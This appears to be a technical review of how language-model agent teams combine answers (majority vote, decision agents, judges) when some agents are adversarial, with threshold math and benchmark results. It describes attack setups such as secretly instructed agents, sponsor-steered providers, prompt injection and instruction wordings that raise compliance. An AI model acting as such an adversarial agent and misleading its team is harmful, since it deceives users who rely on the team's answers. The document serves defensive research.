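# Majority Voting or a Single Decision Agent When Most Agents in a Language-Model Team Are Adversarial

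## How a team of agents turns several answers into one

A language-model agent is a program that gives a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, a task and instructions, and often tools and a memory. Developers sometimes give several agents the same question and combine their answers. As with juries and second medical opinions, if one member makes a mistake, the others may catch it or outvote it. The agents can all run on one model, in which case they differ only because of chance and their instructions, or they can run on models from several companies.

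Many of these teams work in rounds, a pattern that *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes in general terms. In round zero, each agent answers the question alone. In every later round, each agent rereads the question along with its peers' answers from the previous round, then keeps or changes its own answer. Researchers call this exchange a debate. The developer can choose the number of rounds or skip the debate. In either case, the team ends up with several answers that it must turn into one for the user.

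### The vote and the decision agent

The majority vote returns the answer that the largest number of agents gave, with every agent counted equally. If $a_i$ is the final answer of agent $i$ in a team of $N$, the vote returns

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a],$$

where the bracket is worth 1 if agent $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 if it did not. The name is a little loose. As Liu, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, point out, voting theorists would call this a plurality vote, because the winner needs no more than the largest pile. If five agents answer A, A, B, C and D, then A wins with two votes out of five. With two possible answers and an odd number of agents the distinction disappears, and so do ties. In other cases the system needs a tie rule. *The Consensus Trap* fixes one in advance, while Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting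 or Consensus?*, send the agents back for another round of discussion and a fresh vote.

The alternative is to let one agent decide. *AgentCDM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a setup in which several agents each answer the question $s$, and a decision agent then produces the team's answer $a_D$ from its own distribution over answers, $\pi_D(\cdot \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$. Because this expression doesn't count votes, the decision agent may side with a lone dissenter against four others, or return an answer that nobody proposed.

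Decision agents differ in what they read before they answer. An isolated decision agent reads nothing from its peers, so they have no effect on the result. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, call their version a "blind" dictator and pick it at random from the team. If some agents are hostile, the chance of picking one at random equals their share of the team, whereas an operator can designate an agent it has some reason to trust.

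An exposed decision agent reads the other agents' messages before it decides, so those messages can inform or mislead it. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), for example, a "representative" agent receives the question, the answer choices and five peer opinions in random order. Each opinion includes an answer and a rationale, and the representative has to integrate them into a final decision.

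An outside judge also reads what the agents wrote, usually the whole transcript and sometimes only a summary, but it does not take a side or submit an answer of its own. A persuasive falsehood can mislead it as easily as it can mislead an exposed member of the team. Because the judge is separate from the debaters, though, an operator can run it on a stronger model or guard it more closely without changing them.

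### How common each rule is

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies describing 151 debate systems, gathered in searches that ended in July 2025. The agents decide collectively in 52.3% of the systems, and a judge decides in 39.1%. Another 4.0% combine the two, typically by calling in a judge when the agents tie or cannot agree, and the rest use other methods, such as leaving the decision to the user. Only 97 of the 151 systems formalise the step that produces the final answer. Of those 97, 46.4% use majority voting, 20.6% require unanimous agreement, and 13.4% rely on a judge's evaluation of the arguments. How common majority voting is among the other 54 systems is unknown.

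Zhao, Wang and Peng's earlier survey of 52 multi-agent systems, from 2024, found the opposite order, with a single decider most common and plurality voting second. The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different kinds of systems. The 2024 survey includes every sort of collaboration, even simulated software companies where one agent is assigned the role of boss, and it counts judges as single deciders. Motger and colleagues cover only debates, where the agents are peers working on one question. They also note that the field settled on its usual design, including voting, by convention and with little systematic comparison.

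### Why voting is the default among honest agents

Decent evidence supports majority voting as long as every agent is trying to get the answer right. Choi and colleagues ran teams of five agents on seven benchmarks, from arithmetic to medical questions, and compared a plain vote on the round-zero answers with several forms of debate. In one form, a central agent collected its peers' responses and wrote the updated answer each round, so it closely resembles the exposed decision agent. Average accuracy across the benchmarks was as follows:

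| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best debate among peers, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Central agent, range over 2, 3 and 5 rounds | 65.5–66.7% | 56.7–60.9% |

Surprisingly, the central agent did worse on average than a single agent working alone, but the results varied by benchmark. With Qwen, nearly all of the gap between the vote and the two-round central agent comes from two benchmarks, one of arithmetic and one of school mathematics. On arithmetic, the vote scored 99% and the central agent 43%. On the other five benchmarks, the two methods are within a point of each other on average, and the central agent is ahead on the medical questions. With Llama, the vote leads on all seven. Both models are small and now old, so the size of the gap probably has more to do with them than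 with central agents in general.

Two pieces of theory accompany the numbers. One concerns the vote. Suppose there are $K$ possible answers and each agent, independently, gives the right one with a probability that exceeds that of the runner-up by a margin $\Delta$. Choi and colleagues prove that for $N > K/\Delta^2$ the vote fails with probability at most

$$e^{-\left(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}\,-\,1\right)^{2}},$$

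which shrinks towards zero as the team grows. The right answer need not have a probability above one half; it only has to be the likeliest. For a handful of agents this bound is nearly empty (with two answers and a margin of 0.6 it first applies at six agents, and guarantees almost nothing there), and the paper has a separate result for small teams.

Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief during debate as a set of counts, one per answer. For each peer answer it reads, the agent adds one to the matching count. Suppose an agent starts with ten counts, six of them for the correct answer, and reads answers from five peers who are each right 60% of the time. On average it adds three correct answers and two wrong ones, so its belief in the correct answer goes from 6/10 to 9/15, which is still 60%. That belief rises on some questions and falls on others, but its expected value stays the same,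 which makes it a martingale.

The model's weakness is that it counts agents' answers but leaves out their arguments, so a decisive proof has no more influence than a guess. Real agents might respond to good arguments, but in these experiments their average individual accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, much as the model predicts. That may also be why debate followed by a vote scored below a vote alone. If agents copy one another without becoming more accurate on average, the final vote combines fewer independent opinions.

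Other comparisons are less favorable to voting. In tests on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with four options per question, Zhao, Wang and Peng found almost no difference between the two rules for teams of GPT-4 agents. The vote scored 82.5%, and a decision agent that had read the ballots scored 82.1% but required an extra model call. In the *AgentCDM* experiments, the decision agent read its peers' analyses as well as their answers. There Qwen-2-72B scored 72.1% on MMLU with a decision agent and 68.6% with a vote, while Mistral-7B scored 50.9% with a decision agent and 59.9% with a vote. Kaesberg and colleagues varied only the decision rule and found that voting beat discussion-until-agreement by 13.2 points on reasoning tasks but lost to it by 2.8 points on knowledge tasks. None of their seven rules gave the decision to a single agent. Voting is a sensible default among honest agents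 because it takes little compute and rarely does badly, but a capable decision agent with good material to read can still beat it.

### Adversarial agents

An honest agent here is one that tries to answer correctly, though it may still be wrong. An adversarial agent pushes the team toward a wrong answer because somebody has instructed or compromised it. *The Consensus Trap* gives the example of a travel assistant that consults five commercial language-model services about a hotel for a group. Three of the providers have secretly instructed their models to recommend a sponsor's hotel, which has too few rooms. Prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, can have the same effect even when every provider is honest.

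The attack share $s$ is the number of adversarial agents divided by the number of agents in the team, so the travel assistant faces $s = 0.6$. When a team has a decision agent, the share depends on whether that agent is counted. In the set-up of Ko and colleagues, three adversarial peers out of five are 60% of the peers, but half of the six agents when the representative is included.

Adversarial agents are coordinated if they all support the same wrong answer, called the target answer. On a question with four options, three adversarial agents who each pick a different wrong option lose to two honest agents who agree, because each wrong option gets only one vote. If the three share a target answer, they win. When there are only two possible answers, agents that answer wrongly are coordinated even if they didn't plan to be.

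Compliance, or how often an agent told to give a wrong answer gives one, can be surprisingly low. *The Consensus Trap* gave all five agents of a team a mild instruction that only expressed confidence in the target answer. Llama-3.3-70B got 0% right on a task about tracking shuffled objects, but Qwen3-30B still got 75% right on school mathematics, even though the nominal attack share was 100%. The attack share is the share of agents that received the instruction, so compliance has to be measured separately.

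### The usual experiment

In most laboratory studies of the problem, the experimenter takes questions with known answers, secretly tells some of the agents to argue for a wrong answer, gives the rest only the question, and records how often the team is right. In an influential early version, *GPTSwarm*, Zhuge, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether their method for learning which agents in a network should talk to each other would cut off saboteurs. They built teams with equal numbers of truthful and adversarial agents, such as three of each, and gave them MMLU questions. They deliberately chose a majority vote to produce the team's answer, because a further model call at the end might have corrected the errors and made the method's effect harder to see. Mamie and Rao (2025) later ran the equivalent stress test on their own system in *The Society of HiveMind*.

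Later studies set up the adversaries differently. *The Consensus Trap* uses five agents, varies the number of adversarial ones from none to all five, and gives the adversarial agents a common target. Ko and colleagues vary the number of hostile peers from none to five around an honest decision agent. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), which studies agents playing repeated games, does not instruct agents to be adversarial. Instead, a corrupted agent decides honestly, a program reverses the action that the others see, and a separate model call writes a plausible justification for the reversed action. The corruption therefore cannot fail because an agent disobeys. On a two-option quiz, however, reversal would turn an agent's wrong answer into a right one.

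### A running example

In a simple example of the two rules, a team of five agents answers a question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong. Each honest agent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and each adversarial agent always gives the wrong answer. Between zero and five of the agents are adversarial, so the attack share is 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. If the team has a decision agent, it is one of the five, and it is also right 80% of the time when it is honest and isolated.

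These numbers come from a simplified case. With two answers and five voters, there are no ties, and the adversarial agents never split their votes and always follow their instructions, which makes the attack stronger than many real ones. Assuming that agents err independently has the opposite effect. Agents that run on the same model tend to share its blind spots, so the honest members of a real team will often be wrong together.

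## What happens to a majority vote as adversaries approach one half

### The jury theorem with adversarial jurors

The best-known argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published a theorem about juries in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it in modern terms. If a question has two possible answers and each voter independently has the same probability $p$ of being right, with $p$ above one half, then the probability that the majority is right increases with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. This happens because the proportion of correct votes settles near $p$ as the group grows, and $p$ is more than one half.

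*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists five assumptions here: the voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, they judge independently, each picks exactly one option, and there are only two options. An adversarial agent that always gives the wrong answer violates the first two.

Voters' errors may not be independent even when there are no adversaries. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but they can still make the same mistakes if they saw the same misleading evidence. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shared blind spots of language-model agents to common training data, biases from alignment training and the wording of their prompts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models contained only two votes' worth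 of independent opinion. The panel never did meaningfully better than its best single member.

The theorem is more forgiving about unequal voters. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, note that voters' probabilities of being right may differ, as long as the average is above one half. This makes room for adversaries. If a share $s$ of the team is always wrong and the rest are right with probability $p$, the average is $(1-s)p$, which stays above one half only while

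$$s < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}.$$

In the running example, with $p = 0.8$, a large team's vote fails once adversaries pass the limit of 37.5%, well short of a majority. The theorem also implies that when the average is below one half, adding voters in the same proportions makes the wrong answer more certain.

Only part of Condorcet's conclusion holds when voters are not equally reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the majority still becomes reliable as the group grows without limit, but it may not improve with each added voter, because a new voter may be much less reliable than the existing ones. The theorem is therefore of little use for a team of five, where it is easier to calculate the probabilities directly.

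### The running example, adversary by adversary

The right answer needs at least three of the five votes. Adversarial agents never supply one, so with $f$ adversaries all three must come from the $5-f$ honest agents. The probability that the vote is right is

$$P_f = \sum_{k=3}^{5-f} \binom{5-f}{k}\, 0.8^{k}\, 0.2^{\,5-f-k},$$

where $k$ is the number of honest agents who answer correctly.

| Adversarial agents | Attack share | Terms of the sum, from $k=3$ up | Vote is right |
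|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 | 0.942 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.4096 + 0.4096 | 0.819 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.5120 | 0.512 |
| 3 or more | 60% or more | none | 0 |

With no adversaries, the vote is still right when two honest agents are wrong. With one adversary, only one honest agent can be wrong. With two adversaries, all three honest agents must be right, which happens with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$. The vote is then barely better than a coin toss, even though 60% of the agents are honest.

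The vote loses nearly half of its accuracy (0.430 of the original 0.942) before the adversaries are a majority. In larger teams, it loses almost all of its accuracy. The table below shows the same calculation for teams of 25 and 105, with everything else unchanged.

| Attack share | 5 agents | 25 agents | 105 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.942 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 20% | 0.819 | 0.968 | over 0.999 |
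| 40% | 0.512 | 0.398 | 0.260 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Larger teams do better when 20% of agents are adversarial and worse when 40% are, because the breaking point of 37.5% lies in between. Adding agents is therefore a poor defence against a 40% attack, unless the new agents are less likely to be compromised than the old ones. A team of 25 with 12 adversaries still has an honest majority, but its vote is correct only if all 13 honest agents are right, which has a probability of about 0.055.

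These numbers assume that an adversary always complies. If it gives the wrong answer only a fraction $c$ of the time and otherwise answers as an honest agent would, the large-team limit applies to $sc$ rather than $s$. At 60% compliance, the attacker needs 62.5% of the team to have the same effect as 37.5% would with full compliance.

### Thresholds for large teams with several options

Many benchmark questions have more than two options, which usually helps the honest side. Suppose there is one right answer and $m$ wrong ones, and honest agents spread their mistakes evenly, so each wrong answer gets a fraction $(1-p)/m$ of the honest votes. In a large team, the vote shares will be close to their expected values. List and Goodin used this law of large numbers to extend the jury theorem to plurality votes, where the right option only has to be each voter's most likely choice. With four options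 and evenly spread errors, each voter needs only a little more than a 25% chance of being right.

Adversaries change the expected shares. The right answer gets $(1-s)p$ of the votes. If the adversaries are coordinated, their target answer gets all of their votes as well as the honest mistakes that happen to land on it, so it wins when

$$s + (1-s)\frac{1-p}{m} > (1-s)p.$$

Let $a = p - (1-p)/m$, which is the right answer's lead over the target among honest agents. The condition becomes $s > (1-s)a$, and solving for $s$ gives

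$$s > \frac{a}{1+a}.$$

Adversaries who spread their votes evenly over the wrong answers need more members. Every vote that isn't for the right answer then falls evenly on the $m$ wrong ones, and each of those gets $\bigl(1-(1-s)p\bigr)/m$. This exceeds $(1-s)p$ when

$$s > 1 - \frac{1}{p(m+1)}.$$

| Honest accuracy $p$ | Two options ($m=1$), either attack | Four options ($m=3$), coordinated | Four options ($m=3$), evenly spread |
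|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The two formulas agree when there is only one wrong answer. When there are three wrong answers and honest agents have an accuracy of 0.8, an attacker needs 42% of the team to win the vote if its agents all pick the same wrong answer, and 69% if they don't. In a team of five, three adversaries who each pick a different wrong answer lose whenever both honest agents are right, which happens 64% of the time.

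The table also shows how much the threshold depends on the honest agents' accuracy. On two-option questions that honest agents get right 60% of the time, one adversary in six is enough to reach it. A team that withstands an attack on easy questions might therefore fail against the same attack on hard ones.

The assumption that honest mistakes are evenly spread is probably too optimistic. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that language models frequently agree on the same incorrect answer. An attacker who knows which wrong answer honest agents give most often can target it. The formula $a/(1+a)$ still holds if $a$ is the honest lead over the targeted answer. In the worst case, that answer is the runner-up, and $a$ is the margin $\Delta$ in the bound of Choi and colleagues. For $p = 0.8$ and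 four options, the threshold drops from 0.42 to 0.375, the same as with two options, if all the honest mistakes fall on the target. It rises to 0.44 if none do.

An attacker might also be able to choose which agents to corrupt. Lago, Castellana and Nemše (2026), in *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems*, compare two kinds of attack on a panel that votes yes or no. In a random attack, each panel member is adversarial with a fixed probability, regardless of how it would have voted. For $p = 0.8$ this gives the familiar threshold of 0.375. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces only votes that would have gone the honest way, and needs just $p - \tfrac12 = 0.3$ of the panel. The random attack needs more because, on average, a fifth of the agents it corrupts would have voted wrong anyway. Lago and colleagues count the panel as successful if it reaches the decision that the honest population would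 reach, even if that decision is wrong, but the arithmetic is the same. They conclude that no single percentage is safe without knowing how clear the question is, how large the panel is and what sort of attack to expect.

These thresholds all describe large teams. Lago and colleagues find that the team size needed for a reliable result grows with the inverse square of the expected vote's distance from the boundary, so halving that distance roughly quadruples the required size. In an example from List and Goodin, each voter chooses among four options with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The most likely option wins outright only 51% of the time with 11 voters, but 87% of the time with 101. A team of five therefore has no sharp threshold, and its accuracy falls in a few large steps as adversaries are added.

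### When one half is the right number

In the formulas above, a majority vote's threshold, the share of adversaries at which it fails, is one half in general only if honest agents are always right and the adversaries coordinate. With $p = 1$, the honest lead $a$ is 1, so each honest vote cancels exactly one adversarial vote and $a/(1+a)$ is one half for any number of options. If honest agents make mistakes, some of their votes are lost or help the attacker, and the threshold falls below one half. The vote can then fail even when most voters are honest, contrary to a common claim. If adversaries fail to coordinate, their votes are split and the threshold may rise above one half. The two effects can cancel by coincidence, as they do when attackers spread their votes evenly over the wrong answers and honest agents are right half the time on four-option questions.

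Two changes to the assumptions also restore the threshold of one half for imperfect agents. The first concerns what adversaries know. An agent can always give the wrong answer only if it knows the right one or the attacker has supplied a wrong answer to give. If each adversary instead works out its own answer to a two-option question, is right 80% of the time like the other agents, and reports the opposite, it will accidentally vote for the right answer 20% of the time. With one, two, three and four such adversaries out of five, the vote is right with probability 0.850, 0.654, 0.346 and 0.150. Accuracy therefore falls below one half exactly when adversaries become the majority.

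The second is shared error. Suppose that the honest agents in the running example are always all right or all wrong together, and each is still right 80% of the time. Without adversaries, the vote is right with probability 0.8 instead of 0.942, because the agents can't outvote one another's errors. But that probability stays at 0.8 with one or two adversaries, and falls to zero with three.

Correlation between honest agents' errors therefore lowers the vote's accuracy when there are few adversaries and raises it when there are nearly enough to win. If the errors are fully correlated on half the questions and independent on the other half, the vote's accuracy is 0.871, 0.810, 0.656 and 0 with zero, one, two and three adversaries. Real teams probably fall somewhere between full correlation and independence, which may be one reason why two adversaries out of five often lower the vote's accuracy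 by only a few points in the experiments of *The Consensus Trap*.

### Why no way of counting labels gets past one half

*The Consensus Trap* proves that no rule in a broad class does better than a majority vote. The class includes any rule, deterministic or randomized, that uses only the agents' final answers and treats both the agents and the answers symmetrically. Treating agents symmetrically, called anonymity, means that the result depends only on how many agents gave each answer. Treating answers symmetrically means that swapping A and B on every ballot also swaps the rule's chances of returning A and B.

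The proof gives the rule the easiest possible conditions. Every honest agent reports the correct answer, and every adversarial agent reports one common target. The proposition says that no such rule can do both of the following:

- return the correct answer more than half the time whenever fewer than half the agents are adversarial;
- return the correct answer at least half the time when adversaries are a slight majority, meaning $\lfloor N/2 \rfloor + 1$ of the $N$ agents, or three out of five.

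For five agents the proof goes as follows.

1. Let A be the correct answer, and suppose that three honest agents report A while two adversaries report B. A rule that meets the first requirement returns A more than half the time.
2. Swap the labels on the ballots, so that three agents report B and two report A. Because the rule treats answers symmetrically, it now returns B more than half the time.
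3. Keep A as the correct answer. The two agents reporting A are now the honest ones, and the three reporting B are adversaries. This is exactly a slight majority.
4. The rule returns B more than half the time, so it returns A less than half the time. It has failed the second requirement.

For a team of any other size $N$, three becomes $\lfloor N/2 \rfloor + 1$ and two becomes the number of remaining agents. A team of six, for example, splits four to two.

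The underlying problem is that a vote count doesn't show which agents are honest. A three-to-two result looks the same whether the honest agents are the three or the two, so a rule that uses only the count must treat both cases the same way. Mistakes by honest agents would make the correct answer even harder to identify.

The proposition limits how often a rule can succeed against a slight adversarial majority, but the success rate can still be above zero. A rule that returns a randomly chosen ballot also treats agents and answers symmetrically. With three adversaries out of five, it picks an honest agent's ballot 40% of the time. In the running example, this makes it right with probability 0.32, while the majority vote is never right. Without adversaries, the random rule is right with probability 0.8, compared with 0.942 for the majority vote.

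A rule can do better than the proposition allows only if it violates one of the conditions, and each way of doing so relies on information that the vote count leaves out.

A decision rule can treat agents unequally by giving some more weight or letting one decide. A rule that always returns the first agent's answer can withstand four adversaries out of five if the first agent is honest and perfectly accurate. If the first agent is adversarial, the rule fails even when the other four are honest. Unequal treatment therefore helps only if the operator has some reason to think the favoured agent is honest.

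A voting rule can require more votes for one answer than for another. A team that checks payments might reject each one unless all five agents approve. Four adversaries then can't push through a bad payment as long as the fifth agent is honest and spots the problem, but one adversary can block every good payment. Whether this rule is sensible depends on how the harm of approving a bad payment compares with the harm of rejecting a good one.

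An aggregation method can also use the agents' reasoning, not just their labels. Two agents with a correct calculation may persuade a competent reader even though three others disagree. *The Consensus Trap* proposes one such method, in which agents take turns extending a single piece of reasoning. Another is to have a judge read the agents' arguments.

### Why the one-third bound is a different threshold

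Research on networks of computers, some of which are faulty or hostile, gives a different fraction. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger, and some of whom may be traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. With ordinary messages, this is possible only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal, so coping with $m$ traitors takes at least $3m + 1$ generals.

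The case of three generals and one traitor shows where the bound comes from. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that his own order was to retreat. Either the commander sent two different orders or Lieutenant 2 is lying about his, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. If the commander is loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack, so his only safe policy is to follow the commander's direct order. The same goes for Lieutenant 2. But then a treacherous commander can order one of them to attack and the other to retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants will do different things.

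The Byzantine generals problem is hard only because traitors can misreport what others said. If the generals can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, a lieutenant can prove what order he received, and the problem becomes solvable with any number of traitors. Signatures wouldn't remove a threshold for correctness in a majority vote. The vote counter could identify who cast each ballot, but three agents with the same wrong answer would still outvote two with the right one.

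Lamport and colleagues set aside whether the generals' plan is a good one, but suggest that the generals could choose between attack and retreat by majority vote. They argue that a few traitors could then sway the outcome only if the loyal generals were almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice would be a bad one. That argument is reasonable for a judgement call, but not for a question with a right answer. In the running example, if the three honest agents split two to one in favour of the right answer, two adversaries can make the wrong answer win three to two.

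When Lamport and colleagues apply their results to computers, they assume that all working processors produce the same output from the same input. Language-model agents do not meet this assumption. If it holds and the shared output is correct, $p$ is 1 and a simple majority of working machines is enough. *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) describes a system that uses both thresholds. One group of servers agrees on the order of requests and needs $3f+1$ members to tolerate $f$ faulty ones. Another group carries out the requests and needs only $2g+1$ members to tolerate $g$ faulty ones, because the correct servers all return the same result and outvote the rest. To tolerate two faulty servers each, the first group needs seven members and the second needs five.

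The one-third bound doesn't apply when a team sends its answers to one trusted program for counting, because there is only one count and honest members can't end up with different results. It matters when agents have to agree by exchanging messages without a central counter. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested consensus in groups of eight honest agents running on Qwen3-14B and one to four adversarial ones. The adversaries mostly prevented groups from agreeing before time ran out, and seldom steered them to a corrupted value. Groups without adversaries also often failed to agree. The largest attack had four adversaries among twelve agents, and the classical bound requires at least thirteen agents to tolerate four adversaries. The experiments used two sizes of model from a single family and only one adversarial strategy, so other attacks might be better at steering the outcome.

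A verdict that matches the honest majority can still be wrong. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) proves that if up to $f$ agents may be adversarial, a winning verdict is sure to match the honest agents' own favourite only if its lead is larger than $f$, because all $f$ adversaries might be among its supporters and it must still be ahead without them. In the running example with two adversaries, a four-to-one result passes this test, but three-to-two is too close. The right answer can get at most three votes in that example, so it fails the test whenever it wins. The only results that pass are those in which at least two of the three honest agents were wrong, which happens about 10% of the time.

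## Measured accuracy of majority votes when most agents are adversarial

### Five models on six benchmarks

*The Consensus Trap* tested plain majority voting with every possible share of adversarial agents in a team of five. All five agents ran on the same model and answered without seeing one another's work, and the adversarial agents shared a target answer.

Three of the benchmarks are mathematical: GSM8K (school word problems), AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) and MATH500 (harder competition problems). The other three are puzzles. In Track-7 the agent follows seven objects as they change places, and in Logic-3 and Logic-7 it works out the order of three or seven objects from clues. The adversarial agents received one of two instructions. The advisory wording was a statement that the target was definitely correct, and the imperative wording was an order to select it and not consider other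 options.

The table gives the vote's accuracy in percent, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Wording | 0 adversaries | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | advisory | 90.5 | 92.3 | 88.0 | 15.4 | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | advisory | 86.8 | 89.2 | 83.3 | 24.1 | 11.9 | 12.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | advisory | 87.5 | 88.1 | 79.3 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 21.9 |
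| Llama-4-Scout | advisory | 91.9 | 93.6 | 91.1 | 69.7 | 62.9 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | advisory | 90.2 | 91.0 | 88.7 | 80.4 | 70.9 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | imperative | 91.6 | 91.3 | 87.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | imperative | 87.0 | 87.8 | 81.3 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | imperative | 86.4 | 88.4 | 79.8 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout | imperative | 92.0 | 92.8 | 90.1 | 25.1 | 15.7 | 15.1 |
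| Qwen3-30B | imperative | 92.0 | 93.5 | 92.3 | 35.8 | 24.1 | 22.6 |

With two adversaries, the five models averaged 86.1% accuracy under both the advisory and the imperative wording. Adding a third adversary lowered the average to 46.2% with the advisory wording and 13.0% with the imperative one.

Results on individual benchmarks vary even more. Under the advisory wording, adding a third adversary lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 93.0% to 0.8% on Track-7 and from 77.8% to 11.1% on AQuA. Qwen3-30B fell only from 99.2% to 92.2% on GSM8K, and still scored 85.2% with a fourth adversary. With three adversaries, Llama-4-Scout stayed at 92.2% on Track-7 but fell to 21.1% on Logic-7.

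Individual cells in the table deserve some caution. Qwen3-30B teams with no adversaries scored 75.0% on Logic-7 in the advisory runs and 91.4% in the imperative runs, although honest agents received the same question in both. In the advisory runs, the model also scored higher on Logic-7 with three adversaries (82.0%) than with none, which nothing about the attack explains. The collapse in accuracy at three adversaries is much larger than these discrepancies and appears across most of the table.

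### Instructed agents that answer correctly anyway

If the instruction always worked, a team of five adversaries would score zero. Under the imperative wording, Llama-3.3-70B teams scored zero on all six benchmarks, but Qwen3-30B teams averaged 22.6%. Under the advisory wording, Qwen3-30B teams averaged 63.1%. These scores come from votes of five agents, so they are a good but indirect guide to how often a single agent complies. Under the advisory wording, the five models rank in the same order with five adversaries as with three.

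A stronger instruction doesn't always increase compliance. The imperative wording cut the score of all-adversarial Qwen3-30B teams from 68.8% to 9.4% on Logic-3, as expected, but raised it from 51.3% to 75.8% on Track-7. Compliance therefore depends on the combination of model, wording and task, and a measurement on one benchmark may be a poor guide to compliance on another.

The running example can include this. At compliance $c$, an adversary is right with probability $q = 0.8(1-c)$, since it answers like an honest agent whenever it does not comply. With three adversaries and two honest agents, the vote is right if both honest agents and at least one adversary are right, if one honest agent and at least two adversaries are right, or if all three adversaries are right and both honest agents are wrong:

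$$P = 0.64\left[1-(1-q)^3\right] + 0.32\left[3q^2(1-q)+q^3\right] + 0.04\,q^3.$$

At 50% compliance, $q$ is 0.4 and $P$ is 0.617. The same reasoning gives the other entries below.

| Compliance | 0 adversaries | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.942 | 0.819 | 0.512 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.628 | 0.283 | 0.101 | 0.032 |
| 50% | 0.942 | 0.881 | 0.773 | 0.617 | 0.456 | 0.317 |
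| 20% | 0.942 | 0.918 | 0.886 | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.749 |
| 50%, all on the same questions | 0.942 | 0.881 | 0.727 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.471 |

When adversaries comply only part of the time, the vote's accuracy falls gradually as adversaries are added, instead of dropping sharply. At 50% compliance, a team of five with three adversaries has an effective attack share of 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. This is below the large-team limit of 37.5%, and the vote is still right more often than not. A fourth adversary raises the effective share to 40% and lowers the vote's accuracy below one half.

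The last row assumes that every adversary follows the instruction on half of the questions and none does on the other half. Three adversaries are then enough to make the vote wrong on the first half, and adding a fourth or fifth doesn't lower accuracy further. Qwen3-30B's results on Track-7 under the advisory wording (54.4%, 50.9% and 51.3% with three, four and five adversaries) look like this. Llama-4-Scout's results on GSM8K (80.5%, 66.4% and 56.2%) look more like the independent case.

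The vote's accuracy also depends on which agents the attacker controls. In a smaller test on GSM8K and Logic-3, with 36 questions from each, *The Consensus Trap* combined three Llama agents of 70 billion parameters with two of 8 billion and used the imperative wording. With 60% of the agents adversarial, the vote scored 18.1% when the adversaries were the three large agents and 66.7% when they were one large agent and both small ones. The second team had stronger honest agents, but its small adversaries were probably also less likely to follow the attack instructions. In another team, one honest large agent faced four small adversaries and the vote still scored 45.8%, although the adversaries would have won every time if they had all given the target answer.

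A false document that the agent is not ordered to believe is an even weaker influence. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave some agents a misleading passage and let the team debate before voting. On WinoGrande, a set of two-option commonsense questions, teams of five Llama-3.3-70B agents scored 82.7% with no misinformed members, then 79.3%, 74.9%, 72.0%, 66.0% and 65.4% as the number rose from one to five. Accuracy did not drop suddenly when misinformed agents became the majority. The passages did not always convince the agents that received them. In three-agent debates with one misinformed member, that agent opened with the intended wrong answer in only 30–64% of cases, depending on the model and the task.

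### How discussion changes the majority

When agents read each other's answers before voting, the number of wrong votes may differ from the number of adversaries. *The Consensus Trap* tested this with a two-round debate under the advisory wording. Each agent wrote a full answer, read all five, and wrote a revised one, and the majority vote was taken on the revised answers. The adversaries kept their instruction throughout. Compared with a plain vote, debate lowered accuracy by 5.2 points on average with one or two adversaries and raised it by 4.0 points with three or four. Debate also allowed the agents twice as much text.

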